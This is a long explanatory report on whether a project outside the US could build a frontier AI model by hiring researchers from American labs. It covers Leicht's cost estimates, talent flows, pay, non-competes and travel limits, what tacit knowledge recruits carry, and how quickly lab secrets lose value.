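# Building a frontier AI model abroad with researchers hired from US labs, with and without the best coding tools

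## What a frontier project needs, and why countries consider building one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Very few companies have built one, and at the end of 2026 the leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. Most other countries rent access to these companies' models. Some governments and firms have instead considered a foreign project, meaning an effort based outside the United States to build a frontier model. An obvious way to start one is to hire people who have already done the work at a US lab. The idea appeals to allied democracies such as France, Canada and Japan. It is also relevant to China, which already has a much larger AI industry than those countries.

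### Making a frontier model

The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the network predict each fragment of an enormous body of text and code from the fragments before it. Each error produces a small correction to the parameters. After trillions of predictions, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, from a legal brief to a computer program, but is not yet much use as an assistant. Pretraining uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and needs engineers who can keep them all working in sync.

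Post-training turns this raw network into a product. Developers show it worked examples, often written by paid experts, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a human grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. The tasks come in "environments", such as a software project with a known bug and a set of tests that check the repair. Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Much of their skill comes from post-training.

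The two stages draw on different data. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), most of the data a lab needs is public, but the scarcest and most expensive part, expert labelling and annotation, is usually privately owned. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, adds that the leading companies can use records of how customers use their models as a training signal, and can afford to buy the best environments under exclusivity agreements. A new lab has no customers, so it starts without usage records, whoever it hires.

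Both stages depend on experiments. Researchers can't look up the right mixture of data, network design or way to grade an answer, so they try variants on small models, guess which gains will hold at full size, and then commit. Some of the big runs fail too. The price of a single training run is therefore a poor guide to the price of a lab. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which covers hardware and electricity but not salaries. Assuming costs keep growing at the historical rate of 2.4 times a year, they project $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028. They warn that the method is unreliable, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. A lab may make several such runs a year, in addition to its experiments.

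Coding agents now take part in all of this. They write the training code, launch the experiments and report the results, so one generation of models helps develop the next. Running the agents requires additional chips.

### The frontier in December 2026, and a way to measure distance from it

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, Google's newest model, third on the firm's index of AI capability, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth release in seven weeks. A project that takes years to build has to aim to match the models these companies will have when it is finished.

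For measuring how far behind a developer is, the most convenient yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Single tests wear out: once every good model scores near 100%, a test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing models and tests on one common scale. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

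expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate the capabilities and difficulties together, which makes it possible to compare two models even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. It owns the index outright, though Google DeepMind paid for the underlying paper.

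The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. When the index first appeared, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model could complete. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page shows how quickly scores have risen. The model scored 152 and ranked second in the world when it was released in November 2025. About a year later it ranked 65th, and the best score was 173.

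For a foreign project, it is useful to convert a gap in scores from points into months by finding when the best models last had the follower's score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Scores shift whenever Epoch refits the data, so small differences between them are not very reliable. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter but 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, the skill that matters most in a coding agent. Epoch AI also suspects that makers of open-weight models tune them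 more heavily to the tests, in which case the true gap is wider than the measured one. A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Leicht's moonshot

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates the cost of catching up (Leicht, 2026). He wrote it in June, days after the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its leading model, Fable 5. The argument for catching up rests on two premises: the best models confer a decisive economic and military advantage over the second best, and allies cannot count on Washington to let them buy those models. A country that accepts both needs a frontier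 model of its own, at almost any cost. Leicht is sceptical of such projects and had long disputed the premises, but he now found the evidence moving in their favour.

No single middle power could pay for the project or withstand American pressure to stop it, so Leicht proposes a coalition. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia and leave it open to Britain, Japan and South Korea, whose ties to Washington make them more likely to stay out or defect. Members would commit their money on the first day, with no right to withdraw it. The lab would be structured like a US frontier lab and led by a few founders with proven research judgement. Most of its technical staff would be former employees of the frontier labs. Ministers would have no direct control over the lab, and each country would appoint a "project czar" to relay messages between the lab and the government.

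Leicht estimates the whole at about $500 billion over four years, and offers the figures as educated guesses, good to the order of magnitude.

| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to soften domestic opposition, such as energy subsidies and money for host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
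| Rented computing power and public supercomputers for the early period | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Sum | 486–511 |

More than half of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them, and only about an eighth on people. Coding agents are the smallest item at $3 billion, well under 1% of the budget, yet Leicht expects their absence to slow the project massively. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI and other global problems, Leicht said that researchers hired from US labs who had all the chips they wanted but no Codex or Claude Code would be annoyed and "a lot slower". Meanwhile, their former employers would go on using internal agents better than any on sale, and the gap would widen. The difficulty is in getting permission to buy the agents, not in paying for them, because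 the US government or the labs themselves can refuse the sale.

If all goes well, Leicht expects a rudimentary first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. He expects a frontier model perhaps two years after launch. These dates are guesses too, and they assume a good deal of luck with chips and politics.

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. *The Moonshot* can be read as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan is hopeless, and it ends closer to the second. Treasuries would have to commit $500 billion to what they still regard as a speculative technical bet, with no clear buyer for the result. Governments also tend to find the political will after the price has risen. In the interview, Leicht guessed that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips get scarcer, the labs pull further ahead and Washington grows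 more alert.

### Cheaper ways out

Leicht prefers importing AI, and *Import Imperatives* sorts the dangers of relying on foreign suppliers by severity. A supplier may raise prices, which a country can counter by keeping several suppliers. It may ration supply when computing power runs short, and a spread of data centres, some of them at home, gives some protection against this. Or it may cut the country off entirely, in which case no contract is much help. To make a cutoff less likely, Leicht would trade computing power for access. A country would offer a US lab a large data centre, say a gigawatt within one to two years, in return for a written promise that its market will receive the same models as the American one. The lab would then have its own reasons to lobby against a cutoff. Tom Reed, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, objected that labs would be powerless if the US government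 decided to intervene, and Leicht largely agreed for the most security-sensitive models. The bargain protects ordinary commercial access, which is valuable, but does not cover the scenario that motivates the moonshot.

A second option is to settle for a fast follower, a developer that stays a roughly constant number of months behind the frontier. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that people use the phrase for two different things. Some mean a lab that does all its own research but more slowly, which costs nearly as much as leading and earns far less. Others mean a lab that imitates the leaders by studying their released models and training on their outputs (distillation). Imitation is cheaper, but it works only while the leaders keep their best models on sale. Leicht therefore sees a dilemma, because a follower couldn't imitate frontier models if the US withheld them, and importing them would be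 cheaper if it didn't.

This dilemma may be too simple, because access can be partial, or can fail for a year and come back. During that year, a country with a mediocre model of its own is better off than a country with none. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes roughly this case for state-backed labs that aim below the frontier, which would serve as a fallback and give governments more leverage in bargaining for American models. The essay cites South Korean steel as a precedent. The World Bank advised against the industry in 1969, but by 1981 it was describing the Korean company POSCO as the world's most efficient producer. Leicht concedes part of the point in *Import Imperatives*, which gives a modest place to a shared European fallback such as the French company Mistral. But Leicht fears that governments will mistake the fallback for a path to the frontier and force their own industries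 to use it.

The third option resembles the moonshot but costs much less. Abecassis and colleagues, in a proposal from Oxford University's AI governance initiative and partner institutions, want mid-sized economies to pool their chips, data and researchers. Ben Harack, a doctoral student who helped to write it, explained in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that a country acting alone must either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind without it, and that a joint project could avoid both. The group puts infrastructure spending in the tens of billions, while Leicht puts it in the hundreds of billions. Part of the gap arises because the group prices a single cluster and a single run, while Leicht prices four years of a whole lab. The rest comes from the group's hope that new algorithms will make up for fewer chips, for which it cites DeepSeek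 in China and Mistral, which came near the frontier on less money. Leicht replies that the well-known low figures for Chinese models leave out the experiments, the larger training runs since 2025 and the coding agents. His accounting of what it costs to stay at the frontier is more complete, since the Oxford figures cover only the cost of reaching it.

### Moving a lab and staffing a new one

Discussions of hiring researchers often turn to a different idea, moving an entire US lab abroad. This idea was briefly popular in early 2026, when a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led some Europeans to suggest that the company relocate. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, published that March, explained why it could not. A frontier lab consists of relatively few people and a vast stock of chips, and the chips would stay behind. Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 processors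 coming into service at one American project, while all the European Union's public AI supercomputers together held about 57,000 accelerators. If the company left, Washington could cut off access to its American data centres, and no European stock exchange could replace the investors it would lose.

The argument against relocating an existing lab doesn't show that a new lab couldn't hire a few hundred of the same people. Engineers who resign need a visa and a good offer, but they don't need to move a data centre. However, they will arrive without whatever made their old lab impossible to move, which is a risk for the hiring plan.

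Judging any foreign project can therefore start with which researchers might come and how much they would have to be paid, then turn to the knowledge they can lawfully and practically bring. The record of earlier labs built by hiring is the best check on expectations about both. Chips come next, because they are the largest cost and the most vulnerable to a US refusal to supply them, followed by coding agents. The project's pace comes last because it depends on all the rest.

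## Whom a foreign project can hire, and at what cost

### Where top AI researchers work

A foreign project most wants people who have already trained a frontier model. They are hard to count, so discussions of AI talent usually count a larger group instead, researchers who publish at leading conferences. The fullest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), which defines top researchers as people with a paper at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. The 2025 meeting had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced about 40% of them from first degree to current employer. The data come from the website that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026).

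By this measure China has overtaken the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that between 2022 and 2025 the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. More of the researchers took their first degree in China (57%, up from 46%), and more of those graduates now work there (69%, up from 57%). If the proportion of graduates working there had stayed at 57%, China's share would have reached only about a third. Much of the shift probably reflects people who never left China, so it is weak evidence of how easily a project could lure someone away from San Francisco.

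A NeurIPS author may never have worked on a large model, and can be a doctoral student with a few chips. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the previous edition of the same study, used NeurIPS authors to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. An engineer who has kept three big training runs going at OpenAI may have published nothing for years, because the labs keep such work secret. Google ranked first among employers in 2022, but the top three in the 2025 ranking are Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, none of which trains frontier models.

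Estimates from China give a rough idea of how much smaller the relevant group is. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring war, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recalls that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. If the Carnegie sample is representative, some 10,400 NeurIPS authors work in China, so the headhunter's 200 would be at most about 2% of them. The group stays small because people can learn the job only where there are enough chips to practise on. Another recruiter, in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), estimates that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy pretraining.

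The origins of the two groups also differ. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article by Ma, cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held a degree from a Chinese university. That is far below the 57% among NeurIPS authors, though part of the gap arises because OpenAI is an American company and the conference is global. The mix also varies between labs. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. A recruiter therefore can't use the Carnegie percentages to estimate how many frontier researchers might be willing to go home to a given country.

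### Who moves, and where

The best evidence on departures from the United States concerns Chinese researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who had been at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Given the sample size, the true share going to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%. The rate is still low for a period when visa delays and espionage accusations gave people many reasons to leave.

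But a few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten, two founded start-ups and two took leading roles at large technology companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. According to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, the number of researchers across all the sciences returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half came from the United States, and the strongest performers had become slightly more likely to return than the rest. This is compatible with the low rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, because a rising number of returnees can still be a small fraction of those abroad.

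The Carnegie Endowment reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025. This is almost exactly the number of sampled authors who work there minus the number who took their first degree there, so it seems to count decades of moves rather than one year's arrivals. Its ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022, may also reflect decades of moves. Either way, few Americans go to work in China. The Chinese government has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but few foreigners have taken up the offer, judging by the headline of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

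The evidence for Europe is thinner, and the Carnegie study has no separate figure for people who left US labs for European ones. Europe keeps 60% of the researchers who take their first degree there, compared with 77% for South Korea and 89% for the United States, although it has become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022. Allied plans often rely on Britain for talent, but it has only a small share of the world's top researchers, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The best-known departures to European start-ups were by people already in Europe. Mistral's three founders left the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023. US labs also have offices in London and Zurich, and a European project would do well to start recruiting there, since those researchers wouldn't have to move their families.

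Researchers change jobs readily, but usually for another lab that already has chips and a strong model. Most moves are between US labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes these labs as a single ecosystem that keeps hiring from the same small pool. Within a month in 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Shortly afterwards, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly went back to OpenAI. Chinese companies also hire from one another. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team, Seed, in the year to November 2026, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent.

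### Why researchers move or stay

Money is the most obvious reason, and in the American market it increasingly comes as shares. Axios found that some researchers want a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies list on a stock exchange. Some also believe their expertise will lose value as AI takes over more of the research, so they want to earn as much as possible now. Both motives make a state-backed project less attractive, because it can't offer a stake that investors expect to multiply in value.

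Top researchers also say they care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical ideas. A new project starts at a disadvantage on computing power but has more influence to offer, because a researcher who is one of hundreds at Google could set the direction of a smaller lab. A sense of mission can keep researchers at US labs or draw them away. Many people at those labs believe they are already working on the most important problem in the world, while others might prefer to work on it for their own country. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly expressed concern about new staff who come for the money rather than the mission, and a project that pays above the market would have more reason to worry about attracting such people.

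People who went home to China often cite family. *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (凤凰网, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, quotes a researcher who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on joining the Chinese lab Zhipu: "I came back for my wife." Guo Yichen, a founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, says that investors, officials, employees and customers all value such a background more in China than in Silicon Valley. Local governments also help; Shenzhen, for example, gives eligible founders up to a million yuan (about $150,000), which matters to a start-up but would hardly interest a senior researcher at a frontier lab. Some of Guo's peers have since given up their companies and joined big firms for steady pay and plentiful computing power.

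American immigration policy, like family, gives foreign researchers a reason to leave the United States. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas since 2018 and border searches of Chinese researchers' phones and laptops. Yet most of the people they followed stayed. Hostile policy seems to deter new researchers from coming more than it drives out those who have settled, who are the ones with frontier experience.

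An allied project's best recruits are probably its own country's nationals working abroad, especially those who have already made their money or who want more say than they have in their current jobs. There may not be many of them. In 2019, 11% of top researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in Europe. One in ten Chinese researchers went home over six years. If the same share of qualified people accepted an offer, a project would need a pool of 1,500 to hire 150. Much higher pay should persuade more people to accept, but nobody has tested how many more.

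### The staffing budget

Leicht's $500 billion moonshot sets aside about $65 billion for staff over four years. The last two columns below rework Leicht's breakdown of that sum.

| Item | People | Leicht's total ($ billion) | Implied cost per person per year | Total from the stated pay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 | 2.5 | $89 million | 2.5 |
| Senior researchers | 150 | 10 | $16.7 million | 3–4.8 |
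| Technical staff | 3,000 | 40 | $3.3 million | 40 |
| Forfeited shares | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Sum | 3,157 | 62.5 | – | 55.5–57.3 |

The second row contains a mistake. Leicht gives each senior researcher $5–8 million a year, which comes to $3–4.8 billion for 150 people over four years, less than half of the $10 billion in the plan. To spend the full amount, the project would have to pay each of them almost $17 million a year or hire between 310 and 500 of them at the stated pay. The four items add up to $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds to $65 billion, and correcting the error brings the total to about $56 billion. The difference is less than 2% of the whole plan, so it hardly affects the case for or against the project.

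The third row matters much more because it is most of the bill. The average of $3.3 million a year for 3,000 people is a guess about how much cash would replace the shares that US labs hand out. At $2 million, the row would shrink to $24 billion. The calculation also includes pay for all 3,000 from the first day. A lab that hired at a steady rate and took two years to reach full strength would save a quarter of that cost. The estimate for forfeited shares, which Leicht puts at "at least" $10 billion, could easily be too low. It is about $3 million per hire, and an early employee of a lab whose value has multiplied may forfeit far more.

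The planned salaries would attract strong senior people but wouldn't win a bidding war for the most sought-after ones. Leicht bases senior pay, $20–32 million per person over four years, on what Meta reportedly paid when it hired from other labs in 2025. Meta's highest offers were far larger. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, up to $1.5 billion over about six years, well above what the plan reserves even for a founder. The choice of founders matters so much to the plan partly because a respected leader may attract people for whom the project couldn't outbid Meta.

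Pay in China is lower but has risen steeply. 华尔街见闻 reports that ordinary algorithm researchers at the big companies now earn 2–3 million yuan a year ($280,000–420,000), and the best new graduates 5 million or more. Each large company has perhaps 10 to 20 stars on over 10 million yuan, and a handful of people receive more than 100 million, or about $14 million. ChinaTechNews puts the top of the market much lower, at 20 million yuan. The sources may be counting company shares differently, and such packages are rarely public. At 3 million yuan each, 3,000 staff would cost about $5 billion over four years, an eighth of Leicht's figure. A Chinese developer can therefore hire a large team cheaply from people already in the country and save its highest offers for the few researchers it wants to bring back from California.

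### What can stop a person from moving

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids such clauses, and since 2024 it has done so even for contracts signed elsewhere. Most employees there can also resign without notice. Trade-secret law limits what information they may use in a new job, but it doesn't usually stop them from taking the job.

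Britain is stricter, and its courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than necessary. Senior contracts often add a notice period of several months, during which the employer can pay the person to stay at home. In late 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit or ban non-competes. These clauses matter most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and would be an obvious source of staff for a European project. A researcher who sat out a year would come back with dated knowledge.

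Unvested shares are the main obstacle to hiring people in California. Labs typically grant shares that employees earn over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. A project can compensate hires for the shares they forfeit, which is what Leicht's last $10 billion is for. The amount rises with the share price, so a successful stock-market listing would make each hire more expensive. It would also let staff sell the shares they already own, and some of them might then feel rich enough to try something riskier.

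Host governments control their own visas, and Leicht expects a coalition to fast-track them. Recruits may worry more about returning to the United States. A foreign researcher who leaves a US job could find it expensive or slow to come back if the project fails, particularly if the proposed H-1B fee takes effect.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. By September, officials had told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also need approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all restricted staff.

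Separate border rules took effect on 15 September. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), the authorities can now keep a citizen in the country for breaking technology-export rules if the breach endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. The restrictions largely prevent an allied project from hiring senior staff from Chinese labs. They may also hurt China's own recruitment, because a researcher in California who goes home might not be able to leave again. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a suggestion by Bloomberg's reporters that ambitious young specialists may emigrate early in their careers, before the rules apply to them.

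Since October 2022, the US government has required citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to keep Americans out of AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. Neither measure was aimed at an engineer who leaves OpenAI for a lab in Paris or Toronto. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed how quickly the government can use export controls for a new purpose. A project that had hired 50 people from US labs would attract attention, so it would be prudent to make the most important hires before the project became well known.

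### Signs that recruitment is failing

Leicht would approach the founders first, because researchers judge a project by its leaders' research taste and by how free those leaders will be to act on it. If a project announces hundreds of engineers but can't name the person who will decide which experiments to run, the good candidates have probably looked at it and declined. It is hard to make up for the missing leader by hiring more people, because forty capable juniors who have each worked on one part of a training run may not include anyone who has had to decide whether to stop a failing run.

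Early departures are a more ambiguous sign. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year, and several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving, some of them for OpenAI. But Google and ByteDance also lose prominent people and still build strong models, so who leaves and where they go matters more than how many leave. An established lab can replace a senior researcher from within, while a new one may have only one person who understands how its data pipeline or reinforcement learning works. If such people return to their old employers before the first large training run, they have seen the project from the inside and expect it to fail.

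Pay can also give early warning of turnover. If the project has to raise its offers every few months to attract people of the same standard, and those who accept ask mostly about guaranteed cash and hardly at all about chips, it can probably still fill its posts, but with people who will leave for higher pay.

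## What hired researchers bring and what stays behind

A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab hands back a laptop and loses access to the lab's servers, but keeps their memory and skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and which is not written down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but Collins found no team that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had one. A foreign project that hires from US labs is betting that building frontier models also depends on tacit knowledge.

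### What people carry

The most valuable thing hired researchers bring may be their memory of what failed. Labs publish some of what worked but very little of what didn't, so an outsider who reads the literature finds many promising ideas and can't tell which ones fail at full scale. If only three of thirty plausible changes to a network's design work at scale, someone who remembers which three can skip 27 trials. Projects with few chips benefit most from this.

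Recruits also know which questions they can answer with a small model and in what order to run the experiments. For example, a team that tunes its training settings before changing its data has to tune them again.

Diagnosing a failing run is a separate skill. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, during which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Most of the stoppages came from faulty hardware. Other problems don't stop the job. If the model's error rate suddenly jumps, for example, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a chip that returns wrong numbers, or adjustments to the model that are too large. Each has a different remedy, and an engineer who has seen all of them will find the cause sooner. Software handled most of the stoppages at Meta, and staff had to make major interventions only three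 times in those 54 days. An engineer who left Meta would have taken the diagnostic skill but not that software.

Research judgement is the sense of which ideas deserve a large share of the chips. It probably stays useful longer than any particular trick, but it is the hardest thing to check in an interview.

### What stays behind

| Left at the old lab | What it was for | How a new project could replace it |
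|---|---|---|
| Code | Running training across thousands of chips and recovering from failures | Rewrite it, starting from open-source software |
| Data | Filtered text, expert-written examples and records of customer use | Collect or buy the first two; the third needs customers |
| Model weights (trained parameters) | Generating and grading training examples for the next model | Start with an open-weight model |
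| Internal coding agents | Writing code and running experiments | Buy access to public agents, if the seller and the US government allow it |
| Evaluation suites | Private tests of whether a change has helped | Write new ones with paid experts |
| The rest of the team | Knowing the parts of the system that the recruit never worked on | Hire several people who have worked together |

An engineer who ran pretraining at a US lab and moved to Toronto could sketch the pipeline from memory in an afternoon: collect the text, filter it, cut it into fragments, feed it to the chips, save the state regularly and test the results. Open-source libraries cover much of this, so the team could start training a small model fairly soon. The settings the engineer remembers are less useful than they seem, because the best learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) depends on the shape of the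 network, the data and how much of it the chips process at once. The team has to find most of the settings again by training a series of small models. Some mistakes are also hard to notice. If the text filter is slightly worse, training looks normal but the finished model is a little less capable, and it is hard to tell why without the old lab's evaluation suite.

*Training great LLMs entirely from ground zero in the wilderness as a startup* (2024) is Yi Tay's account of training models at Reka, the start-up Tay co-founded after leaving Google. Rented clusters varied enormously in quality, and some broke down every few hours. Tay found the code available outside Google much worse than the code inside it. The team had too few chips for systematic trials, so it relied on instinct and a few small test runs, and still trained models that Tay considered strong. Experience made up for many of the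 missing experiments, although Reka's models were smaller than the frontier models of the time.

### Two views of what the knowledge is worth

Leicht thinks researchers bring valuable knowledge with them, and calls hiring from the labs "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who switch labs take "quasi-proprietary techniques" with them, so no lab keeps a secret for long. A foreign project that hired them would not have to start from scratch. But Leicht also thinks hiring could soon stop spreading these techniques, because labs are splitting up their internal knowledge and agents reduce the need for colleagues to exchange information.

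Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* is more pessimistic. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, judges that what individuals have memorised is "probably insufficient to compete" with companies that stay in the United States. The post makes this claim in one sentence and gives no evidence, since its main subject is how the government could stop a whole company from relocating. The claim also concerns a company that has lost its chips and access to American finance.

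The two positions are largely compatible. Leicht wants to give the recruits three million advanced chips, while Redwood imagines them with hardly any. They would probably agree that what recruits remember isn't enough on its own to create a competitor. They leave open how quickly well-equipped recruits could rebuild what they left behind, and whether their knowledge would still be current when they finished.

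### How long a secret lasts

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for his classic study *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals usually knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year. Staff moving between firms were one channel, along with suppliers, customers and informal talk among engineers.

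Some AI secrets have lasted for less time than that. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but withheld the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. A product launch reveals that a method works, which is a large part of the secret. However, o1 was a favourable case for imitators because its central idea turned out to be fairly simple. Hundreds of small improvements to data and code are harder to guess from outside, and may never leak as a set.

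Knowledge also loses value over time, even if it stays secret. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the best method a departing researcher knows today will need 2.8 times as much computing power as the newest method in a year, and eight times as much in two years. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months that implies 1.8 to 5.3 times as much after one year, and recruits will make new discoveries after they leave. But Leicht's project needs about two years to deploy a frontier model, so the techniques its staff bring can give it a good start but won't be enough to finish.

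Labs are also limiting what each employee knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict some projects to approved staff. While o1 was in development, people could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been cleared for it. Systematic evidence on how widely such rules apply is lacking, and labs have a reason not to make them too strict, since researchers who can't compare notes will repeat each other's mistakes. Agents may reduce this problem, because an employee who can ask an agent to search the records of past experiments has less need to talk to the person who ran them, or to remember the answer. Someone who leaves in 2027 may therefore know less about the lab as a whole than someone who left in 2024.

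### What happens to people who move

The best-known evidence on whether skilled people perform as well after changing employers comes from Wall Street. Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria, in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if fund managers had voted for them in a magazine's annual ranking. Of the stars who changed employers, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

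In a later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda separated the movers by where they went and with whom. The decline was steepest among those who moved alone or joined weaker firms. Stars who moved between equally strong firms recovered after about two years. Those who brought colleagues or moved to a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

This is discouraging for a foreign project, which by almost any measure will start out weaker than OpenAI. But the comparison is loose. An analyst's ranking partly reflects the bank's sales force and clients, and training a model involves no equivalent of either. Some analysts may also have chosen to move because they expected a bad year. AI researchers probably depend more on their employer's equipment than analysts do, since an analyst can work with a telephone and a spreadsheet. The finding about colleagues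 seems more likely to apply to AI researchers than the exact 20% does.

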